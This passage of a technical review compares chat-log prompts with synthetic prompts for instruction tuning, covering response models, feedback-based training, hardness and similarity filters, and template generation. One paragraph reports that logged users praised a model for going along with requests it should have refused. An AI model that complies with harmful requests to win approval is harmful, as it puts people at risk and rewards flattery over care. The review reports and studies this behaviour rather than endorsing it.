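All four models were trained on real users' prompts. The comparisons show that a chat log is enough to train a competent chatbot, but they don't show whether it is better than a curated dataset, because they didn't include one.

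### One base model, many datasets

Zhu, Xu and colleagues compare chat logs with curated datasets more directly, by listing results for Llama-3-8B after training on each. Their main test is AlpacaEval 2.0, in which an LLM judge compares the model's responses with a reference model's. The score is the percentage of wins, and the length-controlled version corrects for judges' preference for longer responses. RealQuestions is the set of 29,000 prompts from their "human" pool with full hardness scores, and SynthQuestions is their synthetic dataset.

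| Training set | Who wrote the prompts | Who wrote the responses | AlpacaEval 2.0 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraChat | a model | GPT-3.5 | 8.3 | 50.6 |
| ShareGPT | users | ChatGPT | 9.1 | 48.7 |
| OpenHermes | mostly models | mainly GPT-4, according to its developer | 9.9 | 67.0 |
| WildChat | users | GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 | 14.6 | 48.8 |
| RealQuestions | mostly users | probably Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 16.8 | not given |
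| SynthQuestions | a model | probably Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 18.9 | 70.5 |

The paper doesn't say outright that the RealQuestions score is length-controlled, but it lists the score beside the length-controlled ones for WildChat and ShareGPT. It also doesn't say what generated the responses in the last two sets, though it calls Llama-3-70B-Instruct "the data generator", and the researchers had discarded the original responses to the human prompts. The results for WildChat, OpenHermes and UltraChat apparently come from earlier reports, so the training settings may differ.

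Training on real users' prompts doesn't consistently give better results than training on synthetic ones. WildChat beats OpenHermes and UltraChat, but ShareGPT, which is also a chat log, does slightly worse than OpenHermes. The best result comes from synthetic prompts.

The strength of the model that wrote the training responses explains some of the ranking. On AlpacaEval without length control, two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo score 9.2 and 9.6, and the model trained on WildChat scores 10.6, so it had already caught up with the chatbot that wrote most of its training responses. Llama-3-70B-Instruct scores 33.2, which leaves a model trained on its responses much more room to improve. This could easily explain why RealQuestions beats WildChat with less than a twentieth as many examples.

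It doesn't explain why WildChat beats OpenHermes, whose responses came mainly from the stronger GPT-4. WildChat's prompts may be the reason, or OpenHermes may contain more short, exam-like answers, which LLM judges of chatbot responses tend to mark down.

The order reverses in mathematics, where training on OpenHermes gives a score 18 points higher than training on WildChat on GSM8K, a collection of school word problems. This fits the second premise, since only about 6% of WildChat's prompts involve mathematical reasoning. The curated dataset therefore seems the better choice for a developer whose users send algebra problems.

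The base model also matters. Zhu, Xu and colleagues trained two newer models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, on 100,000 examples each from OpenHermes and SynthQuestions. SynthQuestions had led by nine points on length-controlled AlpacaEval with Llama-3-8B, but it led by only about one with Qwen2.5-7B (17.3 to 16.1), and OpenHermes was slightly ahead with Qwen2.5-14B (24.9 to 24.3). The smaller sample may also have narrowed the gap, but results from a single base model are too little evidence for ranking datasets.

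### The same prompts with different responses

In *WILDCHAT-50M*, Feuer and Hegde (2025) kept the users' messages from WildChat and replaced the responses. They used more than 50 open models with 0.5 billion to 104 billion parameters, and each model took part in over a million conversations. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B on 250,000 conversations from each of six response models. The last two columns show the percentage of correct answers on a test of following explicit constraints and a test of competition mathematics.

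| Response model | AlpacaEval 2.0 | MT-Bench | IFEval | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 41.0 | 6.86 | 37% | 6% |
| Jamba 1.5 Mini | 25.1 | 6.05 | 26% | 4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 24.9 | 6.23 | 34% | 4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 21.1 | 6.26 | 38% | 4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 17.3 | 6.03 | 29% | 3% |
| Command R+ | 13.4 | 6.05 | 28% | 4% |

With the same prompts, the best choice of response model led to an AlpacaEval score three times that of the worst, so the third premise can't be true in its strict form. A developer who switched chat logs and saw a gain this large would have no reason to credit the prompts without checking the responses.

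Better chatbots don't always generate better training responses. Command R+ is the largest of the six models used to generate responses, but the model trained on its responses had the lowest AlpacaEval score. Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.3-70B score about the same on AlpacaEval, but the model trained on Qwen's responses scored 16 points higher than the one trained on Llama's.

Part of the explanation is style. On 80 MT-Bench questions, Qwen2.5-72B used bold type 741 times and the model trained on its responses used it 808 times. Llama-3.3-70B used it 406 times and the model trained on its responses 331 times. Feuer and Hegde found that the judge's comments more often described the Qwen-trained model's responses as "comprehensive" and "detailed". Mathematical skill barely changed. So AlpacaEval partly measures how far a model has picked up a thorough, well-organised style, and a higher score doesn't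 necessarily mean that users get more accurate answers.

The best model for generating training responses also depends on the model being trained. The Qwen2-7B base model scored 27.1 on AlpacaEval when trained on responses from Qwen2-7B-Instruct and 15.9 when trained on responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The Llama base model scored 21.1 with the Llama responses and 17.3 with the Qwen responses.

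This method has a flaw in longer conversations, because the users' follow-up messages were reactions to ChatGPT's responses. A complaint about a missing column may now come after a table that includes it. The flaw affects all six training sets, but it may make WildChat's later messages less useful than they would be in a live conversation.

Feuer and Hegde also built a training mixture called Re-Wild. It combines about 247,000 WildChat conversations, with responses from Qwen2.5-72B, and about 120,000 curated examples in general knowledge and algebra, chosen to supply skills that chat data lacks. Training on Re-Wild gave a higher average score across nine tests than training on the Tulu 3 mixture, with about 40% as many examples. The two mixtures differ in their responses as well as their prompts, so this result can't show that WildChat's prompts are better.

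In *Building Instruction-Tuning Datasets from Human-Written Instructions with Open-Weight Large Language Models*, Ma, Mizuki and colleagues (2025) removed toxic conversations and duplicates from LMSYS-Chat-1M, which left 453,889 first messages. They then had Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Gemma-2-27B-IT answer these messages. Llama-3.1-8B scored 4.15 on MT-Bench after training on the original LMSYS-Chat-1M responses, even though the researchers had kept the best response wherever a prompt had several. It scored 6.82 after training on Llama-3.1-405B's responses.

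They then translated the prompts into Japanese and repeated the process with five base models. Gemma's responses gave better results than Llama-3.1-405B's for all five, by 0.6 to 1.4 points, whereas in English Llama's had given better results for every model tested.

### Different prompts with the same response model

Ma and colleagues also provide the most direct test of real against synthetic prompts. Their rival is Magpie, whose creators show a chatbot only the marker that opens a user's turn and let it write the user's message itself. Two versions of Magpie have responses from the same models that Ma and colleagues used. They cut their own datasets to the same size and trained Llama-3.1-8B on each:

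| Response model | Prompt-response pairs | MT-Bench, Magpie's prompts | MT-Bench, LMSYS users' prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct | 49,052 | 5.61 | 6.20 |
| Gemma-2-27B-IT | 200,000 | 5.82 | 6.50 |

Using real prompts raised scores by 0.6 to 0.7 points. Replacing LMSYS-Chat-1M's old responses, which came largely from open models of 2023, raised them by 2.7 points. But when two modern models each answered the full set of LMSYS prompts, the choice between them changed Llama-3.1-8B's score by only 0.4 points (6.82 versus 6.40). So once the responses are competent, the choice of prompts can matter as much as the choice of response model.

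Ma and colleagues conclude that the gap comes solely from the prompts, but the way they selected responses may also contribute. They reduced their datasets by keeping the pairs whose responses a model had rated highest, about one pair in nine for the smaller comparison. They say they followed Magpie's filtering method, but if Magpie was filtered from fewer candidates, the responses would still differ in quality. With Gemma's responses, training on the best 200,000 pairs gave a slightly higher score than training on all 453,671 (6.50 to 6.40), so selection can make some difference.

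The other possibility is that LMSYS prompts give a model an advantage on MT-Bench. Zheng and colleagues warned that LMSYS-Chat-1M may include MT-Bench questions, and the cleaning Ma and colleagues describe doesn't include a search for them. Even without copies, LMSYS prompts prepare a model well for MT-Bench, whose questions, according to *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, cover the types common on the LMSYS site. The second premise predicts this benefit. The same prompts might therefore help a model less if its users ask for other things.

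Another base model, OLMo-2-13B, did better overall after training on a multi-turn version of Magpie (6.85) than after training on the LMSYS prompts (6.49). The LMSYS-trained model scored higher on opening questions (7.50 to 7.16) but much lower on follow-ups (5.39 to 6.50). Ma and colleagues had used only the first message of each LMSYS conversation, so that training data contained no follow-ups.

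Zhu, Xu and colleagues found that prompts can also matter when all of them are synthetic. They gave the model trained on SynthQuestions a round of preference training, using 100,000 prompts from one of four datasets. Llama-3-70B-Instruct generated five responses to each prompt, and a separate model selected the best and worst for the training.

| Source of the prompts | AlpacaEval 2.0, not length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
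|---|---|---|
| MAmmoTH2 | 28.5 | 15.6 |
| GenQA | 28.5 | 17.4 |
| OpenHermes | 28.9 | 19.6 |
| SynthQuestions | 33.8 | 24.8 |

The same model wrote the responses throughout, so most of SynthQuestions' lead must come from its prompts. Its lead on Arena-Hard may again reflect a match between its prompts and the test's, because Zhu, Xu and colleagues generated theirs to meet the seven criteria that Arena-Hard uses to select prompts.

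They also tested what makes their synthetic prompts useful. For comparison with their usual method, which starts from a web page and an imagined user, they had Llama-3-70B-Instruct write prompts from examples alone. In one version the examples were a random selection, and in the other they were similar to one another. Each training set had 100,000 prompts:

| How the model generated the prompts | AlpacaEval 2.0 | GSM8K |
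|---|---|---|
| From web pages, including mathematics and code | 15.6 | 58.3 |
| From general web pages only | 15.5 | 50.3 |
| From similar examples, without pages | 10.9 | 45.3 |
| From random examples, without pages | 10.6 | 43.8 |

Adding pages on mathematics and code raised the GSM8K score by eight points and left AlpacaEval almost unchanged, as we would expect if models improve most on the kinds of prompt they are trained on. The general web pages helped on both tests. They give the model topics and situations that it might not generate from a few examples, which is also one reason to use real prompts.

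Basing prompts on web pages may help somewhat less than it appears to, because those prompts came from a dataset in which the researchers had already kept only the highest-scoring prompts on each topic. The researchers don't describe any such selection for the prompts not based on web pages.

### Two logs and two tests

*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* includes a small but cleaner test of the second premise, run as a control for a different question. The researchers took 20,000 random conversations each from LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, had GPT-4o-mini write new responses, and trained Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B on each set. They tested the trained models on MT-Bench, which resembles the LMSYS prompts, and on WildBench, whose tasks come from WildChat but don't overlap with the training data.

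| Test | Model | Trained on LMSYS prompts | Trained on WildChat prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Vicuna-7B | 6.37 | 6.19 |
| MT-Bench | Mistral-7B | 6.02 | 5.96 |
| WildBench | Vicuna-7B | 28.9 | 28.7 |
| WildBench | Mistral-7B | 49.0 | 56.2 |

If matching the training prompts to the benchmark helps, models trained on LMSYS prompts should score higher on MT-Bench and those trained on WildChat prompts higher on WildBench. The differences are clear and in the expected direction for Vicuna on MT-Bench and Mistral on WildBench. The other two differences are smaller than the variation between training runs. Vicuna had already been trained on ShareGPT, which may be why the choice between LMSYS and WildChat prompts made little difference to its WildBench score.

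These effects are much smaller than the 73% preference for matching models that Seegmiller and Preum reported, though near-copies of the test prompts in the training data may explain much of that preference. The effects also come from comparing two chat logs, and which log is better depends on the test, so "real prompts" is evidently too broad a category for choosing training data.

### Learning from users' reactions

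Chat logs also record how users react to responses. A user who writes "shorter, please" has given a correction that no collection of single prompts contains. The main experiment in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* tries to use these corrections. In the 109 conversations that the researchers labeled by hand, feedback was common in later messages, and most of it was negative. Their method has three steps:

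1. Find a response that the user criticized or asked to have changed.
2. Show GPT-4o-mini the original prompt, the response and the user's complaint, and have it write a better response.
3. Train a model to give the new response to the original prompt, without seeing the complaint.

For example, if a user asked for a summary and then complained that it was too long, the model learns to write a short one the first time.

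To find out what the complaints contribute, the researchers also trained models on fresh responses that GPT-4o-mini wrote without seeing them. These are the results for WildChat:

| Prompts and responses | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Random prompts, fresh responses | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
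| Prompts that led to complaints, fresh responses | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Prompts that led to complaints, responses based on the complaints | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Training with the complaints gave the best results on MT-Bench but the worst of the three training methods on WildBench, where Vicuna scored lower than before training. The researchers suggest that corrections may help with easy tasks but not with hard ones. Their other explanation is that WildBench's prompts state explicitly what the user wants, while the complaints teach a model to guess at wishes the prompt doesn't mention. A model that has learned to shorten summaries unasked may also shorten one when the user wanted detail.

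The prompts that led to complaints weren't especially useful either. When trained on these prompts with fresh responses, both models scored slightly lower on WildBench than when trained on random prompts, so a prompt isn't necessarily worth training on just because a model answered it poorly.

Praise is even harder to use for training. In both logs, prompts whose responses earned praise were slightly more toxic than average. The researchers read some of these conversations and found users thanking the model for going along with requests it should have refused. Training that encouraged praised responses and discouraged criticized ones lowered Vicuna's WildBench score from 26.0 to 24.3 with WildChat data and to 21.3 with LMSYS data.

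Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use follow-up messages without writing new responses. Their method, SDPO, has a model read each token of a logged response twice, once with only the conversation up to that point and once with the user's next message as well. Write x for the conversation so far, o for the user's next message and yᵢ for a token of the response. The training signal for that token is

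Aᵢ = log [ p(yᵢ | x, o, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁) / p(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁) ].

Training makes the token more likely if Aᵢ is positive and less likely if it is negative. In one of their examples, the user wants a yes-or-no answer to whether water is wet, the model adds an explanation, and the user objects. Suppose the model gives the comma after "YES" a probability of 0.6 without the objection in its context and 0.1 with it. Then Aᵢ = ln(0.1/0.6), or about −1.8, and the model learns to stop after "YES". If the user's next message changes the subject, the two probabilities are similar and the model learns little.

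The researchers describe their training data as raw conversations, but their main results come from WildFeedback, a 3% selection of WildChat that favors conversations with signs of feedback. They also ran SDPO on a random sample of WildChat of the same size, about 14,000 conversations. The results for Qwen3-8B are:

| Test | Before training | WildFeedback | Random WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
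| IFEval | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| Arena-Hard, hard prompts | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Arena-Hard, creative writing | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

Training on unselected conversations gave small gains on three tests and small losses on the other two. With conversations selected for feedback, all three gains were larger and both losses became gains.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B on the logged responses in WildFeedback with ordinary instruction tuning. Its AlpacaEval score fell from 37.9 to 18.9, and its score on Arena-Hard's hard prompts fell from 9.0 to 3.1. Its scores on the other tests, including creative writing, fell too. In 2023, training on WildChat's responses had turned a base model into a respectable chatbot, but Qwen3-4B had already had extensive instruction tuning, and imitating GPT-3.5 Turbo made it worse. An old log's prompts can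 still be useful even when training on its responses makes a model worse.

The SDPO results show that a model can learn from real conversations. The researchers didn't also run SDPO on simulated conversations, so it's unclear whether the users have to be real.

### How well the evidence supports each premise

The first premise, that users' prompts differ from curated ones, is true but too general to guide training. WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, both collections of real users' prompts, also differ from each other, and a developer needs to know which differences affect the results.

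Several results support the second premise, that training prompts should resemble the ones a model will receive. Mathematics prompts help most on mathematics tests, conversations with several rounds help on follow-up questions, and models trained on a chat log tend to do better on the test that resembles that log. However, these experiments used standard tests, and none measured whether a model's later users were more satisfied. The premise also doesn't always favor real prompts, since a curated dataset may be the closer match if a developer's users want help with algebra.

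The third premise is wrong if it means that the responses don't matter. Models trained on the same WildChat prompts scored 13.4 with one set of responses and 41.0 with another on AlpacaEval. The weaker claim that real prompts help when the same model writes all the responses is plausible, but the direct evidence for it is limited to two comparisons by Ma and colleagues. Both used Llama-3.1-8B, one family of synthetic prompts, and an 80-question test that resembles the LMSYS prompts and may overlap with them. SynthQuestions' results suggest that synthetic prompts can provide some of the same benefit if a model bases them on varied source material.

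## Which prompts to select, and whether to rewrite them

The latest WildChat release holds more than three million conversations. It would be expensive to have a strong model write new responses to all of them, and many are greetings or copies anyway. Developers therefore have to choose, and most recent methods follow one of three policies or combine them:

- **Keep the hardest prompts**, because a model may learn little from tasks it can already do.
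- **Match the prompts expected in use**, by keeping those most similar to a sample from the target users or tasks.
- **Generate new prompts modelled on real ones**, changing the details, adding some or taking some out.

Suppose a developer is building an assistant whose users mostly want help with everyday writing and practical advice. The table gives the estimated results of applying each policy to ten invented prompts, based on how existing methods treat similar prompts.

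| Prompt | Keep the hardest | Match expected use | Generate from real prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| "hi" | drop | keep one copy | drop, as there is nothing to vary |
| "What's the boiling point of ethanol?" | drop | drop | ask about acetone |
| "make this less angry", with an email to a landlord | drop | keep | invent an email to a bank |
| "my sourdough is flat again, help" | drop | keep | often add the flour, timings and temperature |
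| "Write a toast for my brother's retirement" | drop | keep | add a career and a hobby |
| A spreadsheet formula that returns an error, with no question | depends on the annotator | drop | often add the missing question |
| "Find every whole number n for which n + 3 divides n² + 3" | keep | drop | change the numbers |
| A table comparing a translator's UK tax as a sole trader and as a company, on £60,000 a year | keep | keep if users ask for business advice | change the job and income |
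| A bot's 300-word template for image descriptions | keep | drop if the sample excludes bots | fill in more subjects |
| "same story but the dragon is a dentist" | drop | keep | invent the earlier story |

The hardness filter and the matching policy lead to very different selections here. The filter keeps the mathematics problem, the tax question and the bot's template, at most one of which resembles what the assistant's users will send. It drops the email, bread and toast prompts, which are what those users will send.

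### The case for hard prompts

Deita, by Liu and colleagues, ranks prompt-response pairs by multiplying the prompt's complexity score by the response's quality score. It then works down the ranking and skips any pair too similar to one it has already chosen. Good results from Deita are therefore only partly evidence that selecting complex prompts helps.

Yin and colleagues tested difficulty more directly with PiKa, their set of prompts that GPT-4o wrote while playing specialists. They trained models on 10,000 examples from each of several versions and compared them on AlpacaEval 2.0:

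| Training prompts | Mean difficulty (1–10) | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PiKa, low difficulty | 2.91 | 15.0% | 21.9% |
| PiKa, medium difficulty | 3.64 | 17.8% | 24.4% |
| PiKa, expert | 7.39 | 30.3% | 31.0% |
| Written without specialist roles | 3.11 | 15.5% | 13.8% |

Among the three PiKa versions, harder prompts gave better models. But the model trained on the prompts in the last row scored eight points lower on the length-controlled measure than the model trained on those in the first, even though its prompts were slightly more difficult. Something other than difficulty must explain that gap, perhaps the range of subjects that the specialist roles bring in.

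Longer responses may also explain part of the improvement. When prompt difficulty increased from low to expert, the ordinary win rate doubled, while the length-controlled win rate rose by about 40%. Expert questions tend to get long answers, and responses in the full PiKa dataset average more than 5,300 characters.

With all 30,000 examples, the PiKa model scored 32.8 on the length-controlled measure, compared with 14.8 for a model trained on 652,000 WildChat conversations. This is weak evidence about the prompts, because GPT-4o wrote several responses to each PiKa prompt and a reward model, which scores responses for quality, picked the best, while most of WildChat's responses came from GPT-3.5 Turbo. On six tests with fixed answers, such as MMLU and GSM8K, the two models averaged about the same, at 63.5 and 64.0.

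Du and colleagues combined hard prompts with rare ones. From a pool of about seven million examples, they kept around 1.2 million that met at least one of four conditions:

- The loss on the response fell unusually little after some training.
- The prompt had a rare tag, which marks an uncommon skill or subject.
- It had more than four tags.
- The loss was more than 1.96 standard deviations above the mean.

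They then used Evol-Instruct to make these prompts even harder. Llama-3-8B scored 36.2 on AlpacaEval 2.0 after training on the resulting data, but the new responses may account for much of this score, as they may for PiKa.

The conditions based on loss risk collecting bad answers along with hard questions if they keep high-loss examples. Loss can be high because the task is beyond the model, but also because the response is wrong, garbled or about something else.

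Another method, RIP (Rejecting Instruction Preferences, 2025), filters WildChat prompts for preference training in almost the opposite way. A model writes several responses to each prompt, and a reward model scores them. RIP drops the prompt if the worst response scores very low or far below the best one, on the assumption that poor prompts produce erratic responses. Its developers reported gains on AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and WildBench over training on unfiltered prompts. But RIP might well remove a task that the model often fails, which a hardness filter would keep. Its results therefore support filtering WildChat, but not keeping the hardest prompts.

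### The evidence against

*OpenDataArena* reports the largest test of what makes a dataset useful. The researchers fine-tuned the same few base models separately on each of more than 120 datasets, in over 600 training runs, and scored the datasets on dozens of properties. They calculated rank correlations between these scores and the models' results. A correlation of 1 means the datasets come in the same order whether ranked by score or by model results, −1 means the reverse order, and 0 means no relationship.

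Prompt complexity was almost unrelated to overall results. Other properties had strong correlations that changed sign between subjects:

| Property of the dataset | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the responses | 0.81 | −0.29 |
| How likely the prompts are to need multi-step reasoning | −0.69 | 0.54 |
| Clarity of the prompts | −0.51 | not given |

The researchers conclude that a training example's value depends mainly on its response. This fits the experiments in which new responses to the same WildChat prompts tripled a model's AlpacaEval score.

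However, correlations across whole datasets don't show what happens when a developer filters one of them. For example, one dataset might have easy prompts and excellent responses, while another has hard prompts and careless responses. A model trained on the easy set might score 60, and a model trained on the hard set 55. Keeping only the harder half of each dataset could still raise the scores to 63 and 58. Harder prompts would then correlate with lower scores across the two datasets, even though filtering for them helps in both.

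The negative correlation for clarity is an even less reliable guide, since nobody would expect harder-to-read mathematics problems to improve a model. The datasets' dates may explain it. *OpenDataArena* found that Qwen2.5-7B scored around 35 in mathematics after training on datasets from 2023, and about 56 after training on those from the third quarter of 2025. The newer datasets often contain long worked solutions from reasoning models. If they also state their problems more tersely, clarity will correlate with poor results without causing them.

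The results also depend on the choice of tests. The 22 benchmarks cover reading comprehension, exam questions, mathematics, code and reasoning puzzles. IFEval, which checks constraints such as word counts, comes closest to everyday requests. None of the benchmarks would show whether a model had become better at rewriting an angry email in a calmer tone, so prompts that help with such requests could look worthless in these results.

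The same dataset can also be good for one model and poor for another. *OpenDataArena* ranked 23 datasets by how well they trained Qwen2.5, then by how well they trained Qwen3. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.90 in mathematics but −0.32 on general tests. With only 23 datasets, the negative correlation could be due to chance, but the two general rankings show no sign of agreement. One set of responses to mathematics problems ranked first for general ability with Qwen2.5 and 20th with Qwen3. LIMO, a set of 817 carefully chosen mathematics problems, lowered Llama-3.1-8B's mathematics results, although small sets of this kind can work for stronger models. A developer who filters for difficulty therefore needs to measure it on the model they intend to train.

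Han and Huang (2026), in *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?*, approached the question through single examples instead of whole datasets. They asked whether a difficult example helps a model with similar tasks. Their measure of difficulty was IFD, which compares how well a model predicts a response with and without the prompt. To measure helpfulness, they showed the model an example a, followed by a related prompt b, and calculated

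influence of a on b = IFD(b) − IFD(b after seeing a).

A positive number means that the example made the related response easier to predict. The researchers averaged this over several related prompts for each example, then compared the ranking by difficulty with the ranking by influence in two synthetic datasets:

| | Alpaca-GPT4 | WizardLM | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0 |
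| Overlap between the top 10% of each ranking | 10.1% | 14.4% | 10% |
| Overlap between the top 30% | 38.7% | 36.5% | 30% |
| Overlap between the top 50% | 64.8% | 59.4% | 50% |

Both correlations are positive, so harder examples were somewhat more helpful on average, although Han and Huang's abstract describes the relationship as negative. A bigger problem for hardness filtering is that the hardest tenth of Alpaca-GPT4 contained no more of the most helpful examples than a random tenth would. Moderate difficulty may therefore be a good sign, but we can infer little from extreme difficulty. Prompts with a high IFD are often open-ended, such as requests for a poem, and one poem may not make another much easier to predict.

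The training results are kinder to the filter. Han and Huang trained Llama-3.1-8B on a tenth of each dataset and had GPT-4.1-mini compare the responses with those of a model trained on everything. They calculated (wins − losses) / number of prompts + 1, so a score of 1 means that the two models were level:

| How they chose the tenth | Alpaca-GPT4 | WizardLM |
|---|---|---|
| Highest IFD | 1.20 | 1.19 |
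| Deita | 1.08 | 1.11 |
| Highest influence, with limits on similarity | 1.22 | 1.17 |

Selecting examples by IFD worked about as well as the new method, and every selected tenth of the data gave better results than the full dataset. These comparisons don't include a randomly chosen tenth, so some of the improvement may come from using less data, regardless of which examples were selected.

### What a hardness filter loses

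The email, toast and bread prompts in the first table have low scores because they are short and ask for nothing technical. They are still useful for training because each leaves out information, and the model has to decide how to respond without it. For the email, it can rewrite the text, since the tone is clear and the user can easily ask for another version. For the toast, it might write a draft with marked spaces for a story about the brother. For the bread, it might list the most likely causes and ask how long the dough rose and how warm the kitchen was.

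A dataset without such prompts has no examples that show a model when to ask, when to guess and how to state its assumptions. Filters based on the Arena-Hard criteria are especially likely to remove them, because a prompt earns a point for being specific. RIP could remove them because their responses can get very different reward scores, for example when one response to the bread prompt asks a sensible question and another blames the wrong ingredient.

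A developer who keeps vague prompts also needs responses that contain a clarifying question when the possible readings lead to very different answers, and that otherwise complete the task.

Easy prompts also teach a model when to be brief. Training only on expert questions with answers of several thousand characters gives a model few examples of one-line replies, and one line is enough to answer the ethanol question.

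### Matching a sample of target prompts

Selection by similarity starts with a small set of target examples and searches a large pool for training pairs that resemble them. The simplest methods compare the text. BM25, a standard search-engine formula, counts shared words and gives more weight to rare ones. RDS compares the vectors a language model produces when it processes each example.

LESS, from 2024, compares what a model would learn from the examples. The gradient of a training pair describes how the model's parameters should change to reduce the loss on that pair. If two pairs call for similar changes, training on one should help with the other, even if they have few words in common. LESS first trains the model briefly on a random part of the pool and saves several checkpoints along the way. For a candidate x and a target example v, it then calculates

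influence(x, v) = Σᵢ ηᵢ cos(gᵢ(x), gᵢ(v)), summed over the checkpoints i,

where gᵢ(x) is the parameter update that x would cause at checkpoint i and ηᵢ is the average learning rate at that stage. The candidates with the highest influence make up the training set.

This can select many versions of the same example. Zhao, Kawanishi and colleagues (2026), in *Query-Based Submodular Data Selection for Efficient Instruction Tuning*, add a penalty for redundancy. Their method, QSGS, looks for a set S with a high value of

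f(S) = Σ relevance(x) − λ Σ w(x, x′),

where relevance(x) is the total influence of x on the target examples, w(x, x′) measures how similar the updates from two chosen examples are, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A program builds the set one example at a time. At each step, it adds the candidate with the highest relevance minus 2λ times its total similarity to the examples already chosen.

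An invented case with one checkpoint and one target shows the effect. The program has already chosen a request for a retirement toast. It can now add a request for a leaving speech, which is almost the same task, or one for a condolence note. With λ = 0.2, the scores are:

| Candidate | Relevance | Similarity to the toast (w) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving speech | 0.88 | 1.9 | 0.88 − 0.4 × 1.9 = 0.12 |
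| Condolence note | 0.70 | 1.4 | 0.70 − 0.4 × 1.4 = 0.14 |

Ranking by relevance alone would select the speech, but QSGS selects the note.

In their experiments, the pool held about 270,000 pairs from FLAN, Dolly, OpenAssistant and a collection of worked reasoning problems. The targets were sample questions from three tests: MMLU (exam questions), TydiQA (questions about passages in nine languages) and BBH (reasoning puzzles). Each method selected 0.5% of the pool, or about 1,350 pairs, to train Llama-2-7B:

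| Training data | MMLU | TydiQA | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole pool | 51.6 | 54.0 | 43.2 |
| Random 0.5% | 45.0 | 48.4 | 35.7 |
| RDS | 45.0 | 48.6 | 36.7 |
| LESS | 45.2 | 50.2 | 38.3 |
| BM25 | 46.6 | 49.7 | 39.8 |
| QSGS | 47.9 | 52.3 | 40.1 |

QSGS did best on all three tests, although on BBH it was barely ahead of BM25, which takes almost no compute to run. LESS hardly beat a random sample on MMLU with so few examples, but with 5% of the pool it scored 50.2, compared with 46.5 for a random sample and 51.1 for QSGS. Redundancy does more harm when few examples are selected.

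These results support training on examples that resemble the target, but the targets were test questions. To apply the method to the writing assistant, a developer would replace those questions with a sample of users' prompts. Each prompt would also need a good response before the search could begin, because gradients depend on both the prompt and the response. If the responses are poor, the search will favor training pairs that teach the same faults.

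Second, the sample has to represent the users. A few hundred random prompts from WildChat could include dozens from a single bot, and the selection would then favor prompts that resemble the bot's template. A careful sample would limit the number of prompts per user. Even that sample would reflect what people ask of today's product, and they may have stopped asking for things it does badly.

### Building new prompts from real templates

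A pool may not contain what the target users need. Generation can fill such gaps, and real prompts can serve as the pattern. Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch (2026), in *FineInstructions*, did this on the largest scale so far:

1. They collected about 21.5 million queries from 20 sources, including WildChat, LMSYS-Chat-1M, search questions, forums and older instruction datasets, and removed harmful queries and those that overlapped with common tests.
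2. A small language model replaced the specific parts of each query with labelled blanks. It also described the kind of document that could fill the blanks and answer the query. This produced about 18 million templates.
3. For each web document in a large collection, a search program found templates with a suitable description.
4. Another small model filled in the blanks and put together an answer, taking at least 80% of its text directly from the document.
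5. A judge model scored each pair from 1 to 5, and the researchers kept those with at least 4.

For example, the question about ethanol becomes "What's the boiling point of [chemical]?", and filling in the blank from a web page about solvents produces a question about acetone. The wording comes from a user and the facts come from a page that a person wrote, which leaves less for the models to make up.

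The researchers pretrained on the pairs instead of ordinary web text. They trained models with 1.8 billion parameters on equal amounts of text, about 300 billion tokens, derived from the same web collection. MixEval tests mostly knowledge, and MT-Bench-101 grades open-ended answers out of 10.

| Training text | MixEval | MixEval-Hard | MT-Bench-101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original web documents | 24.0 | 17.1 | 3.5 |
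| Question-answer pairs from an earlier method | 27.1 | 18.9 | 3.4 |
| FineInstructions | 33.0 | 21.8 | 3.9 |

On AlpacaEval, the judge preferred the FineInstructions model to the first model 64% of the time and to the second 76% of the time. The comparison with the earlier question-answer pairs is fairer, because web documents alone give a model few examples of how to answer requests. But FineInstructions differs from the earlier method in its templates, quoted answers and final filter. To find out what the users' wording contributes, the researchers would have to run the same procedure with templates invented by a model.

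Relatively few of the pairs imitate chatbot users. About half come from templates based on GooAQ, a collection of search questions, 27% from Reddit, about 9% from LMSYS-Chat-1M, and about 6% from WildChat. The method also favors requests that an existing document can answer, so it has no obvious way to produce personal requests, such as writing a toast for the user's brother or correcting the user's email. Patel and colleagues report that long, complex templates were hard to match with documents and fill in, so the method probably also excludes some of the most demanding real requests.

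### Simulated users and blurred prompts

Templates also can't produce a user's next message, because it depends on the model's answer. A simulated user, such as a model trained on the user messages in a log, can. That model can learn habits such as writing in fragments and leaving out context, but it will also learn the bots' templates unless the developer removes them from the log first.

The alternative is to give an ordinary chatbot a description of a user and tell it to act as that user. *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) does this in UserVille, a training environment for agents that fix software or search for information. A model rewrites precise prompts from existing tests, keeping the user's aim but leaving out details. For instance, "dates before 1970 become 1 January 1970 in exported files when the time zone is Tokyo" might become "dates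 come out wrong when I export". The simulated user still has the precise version and can use it to answer the agent's questions.

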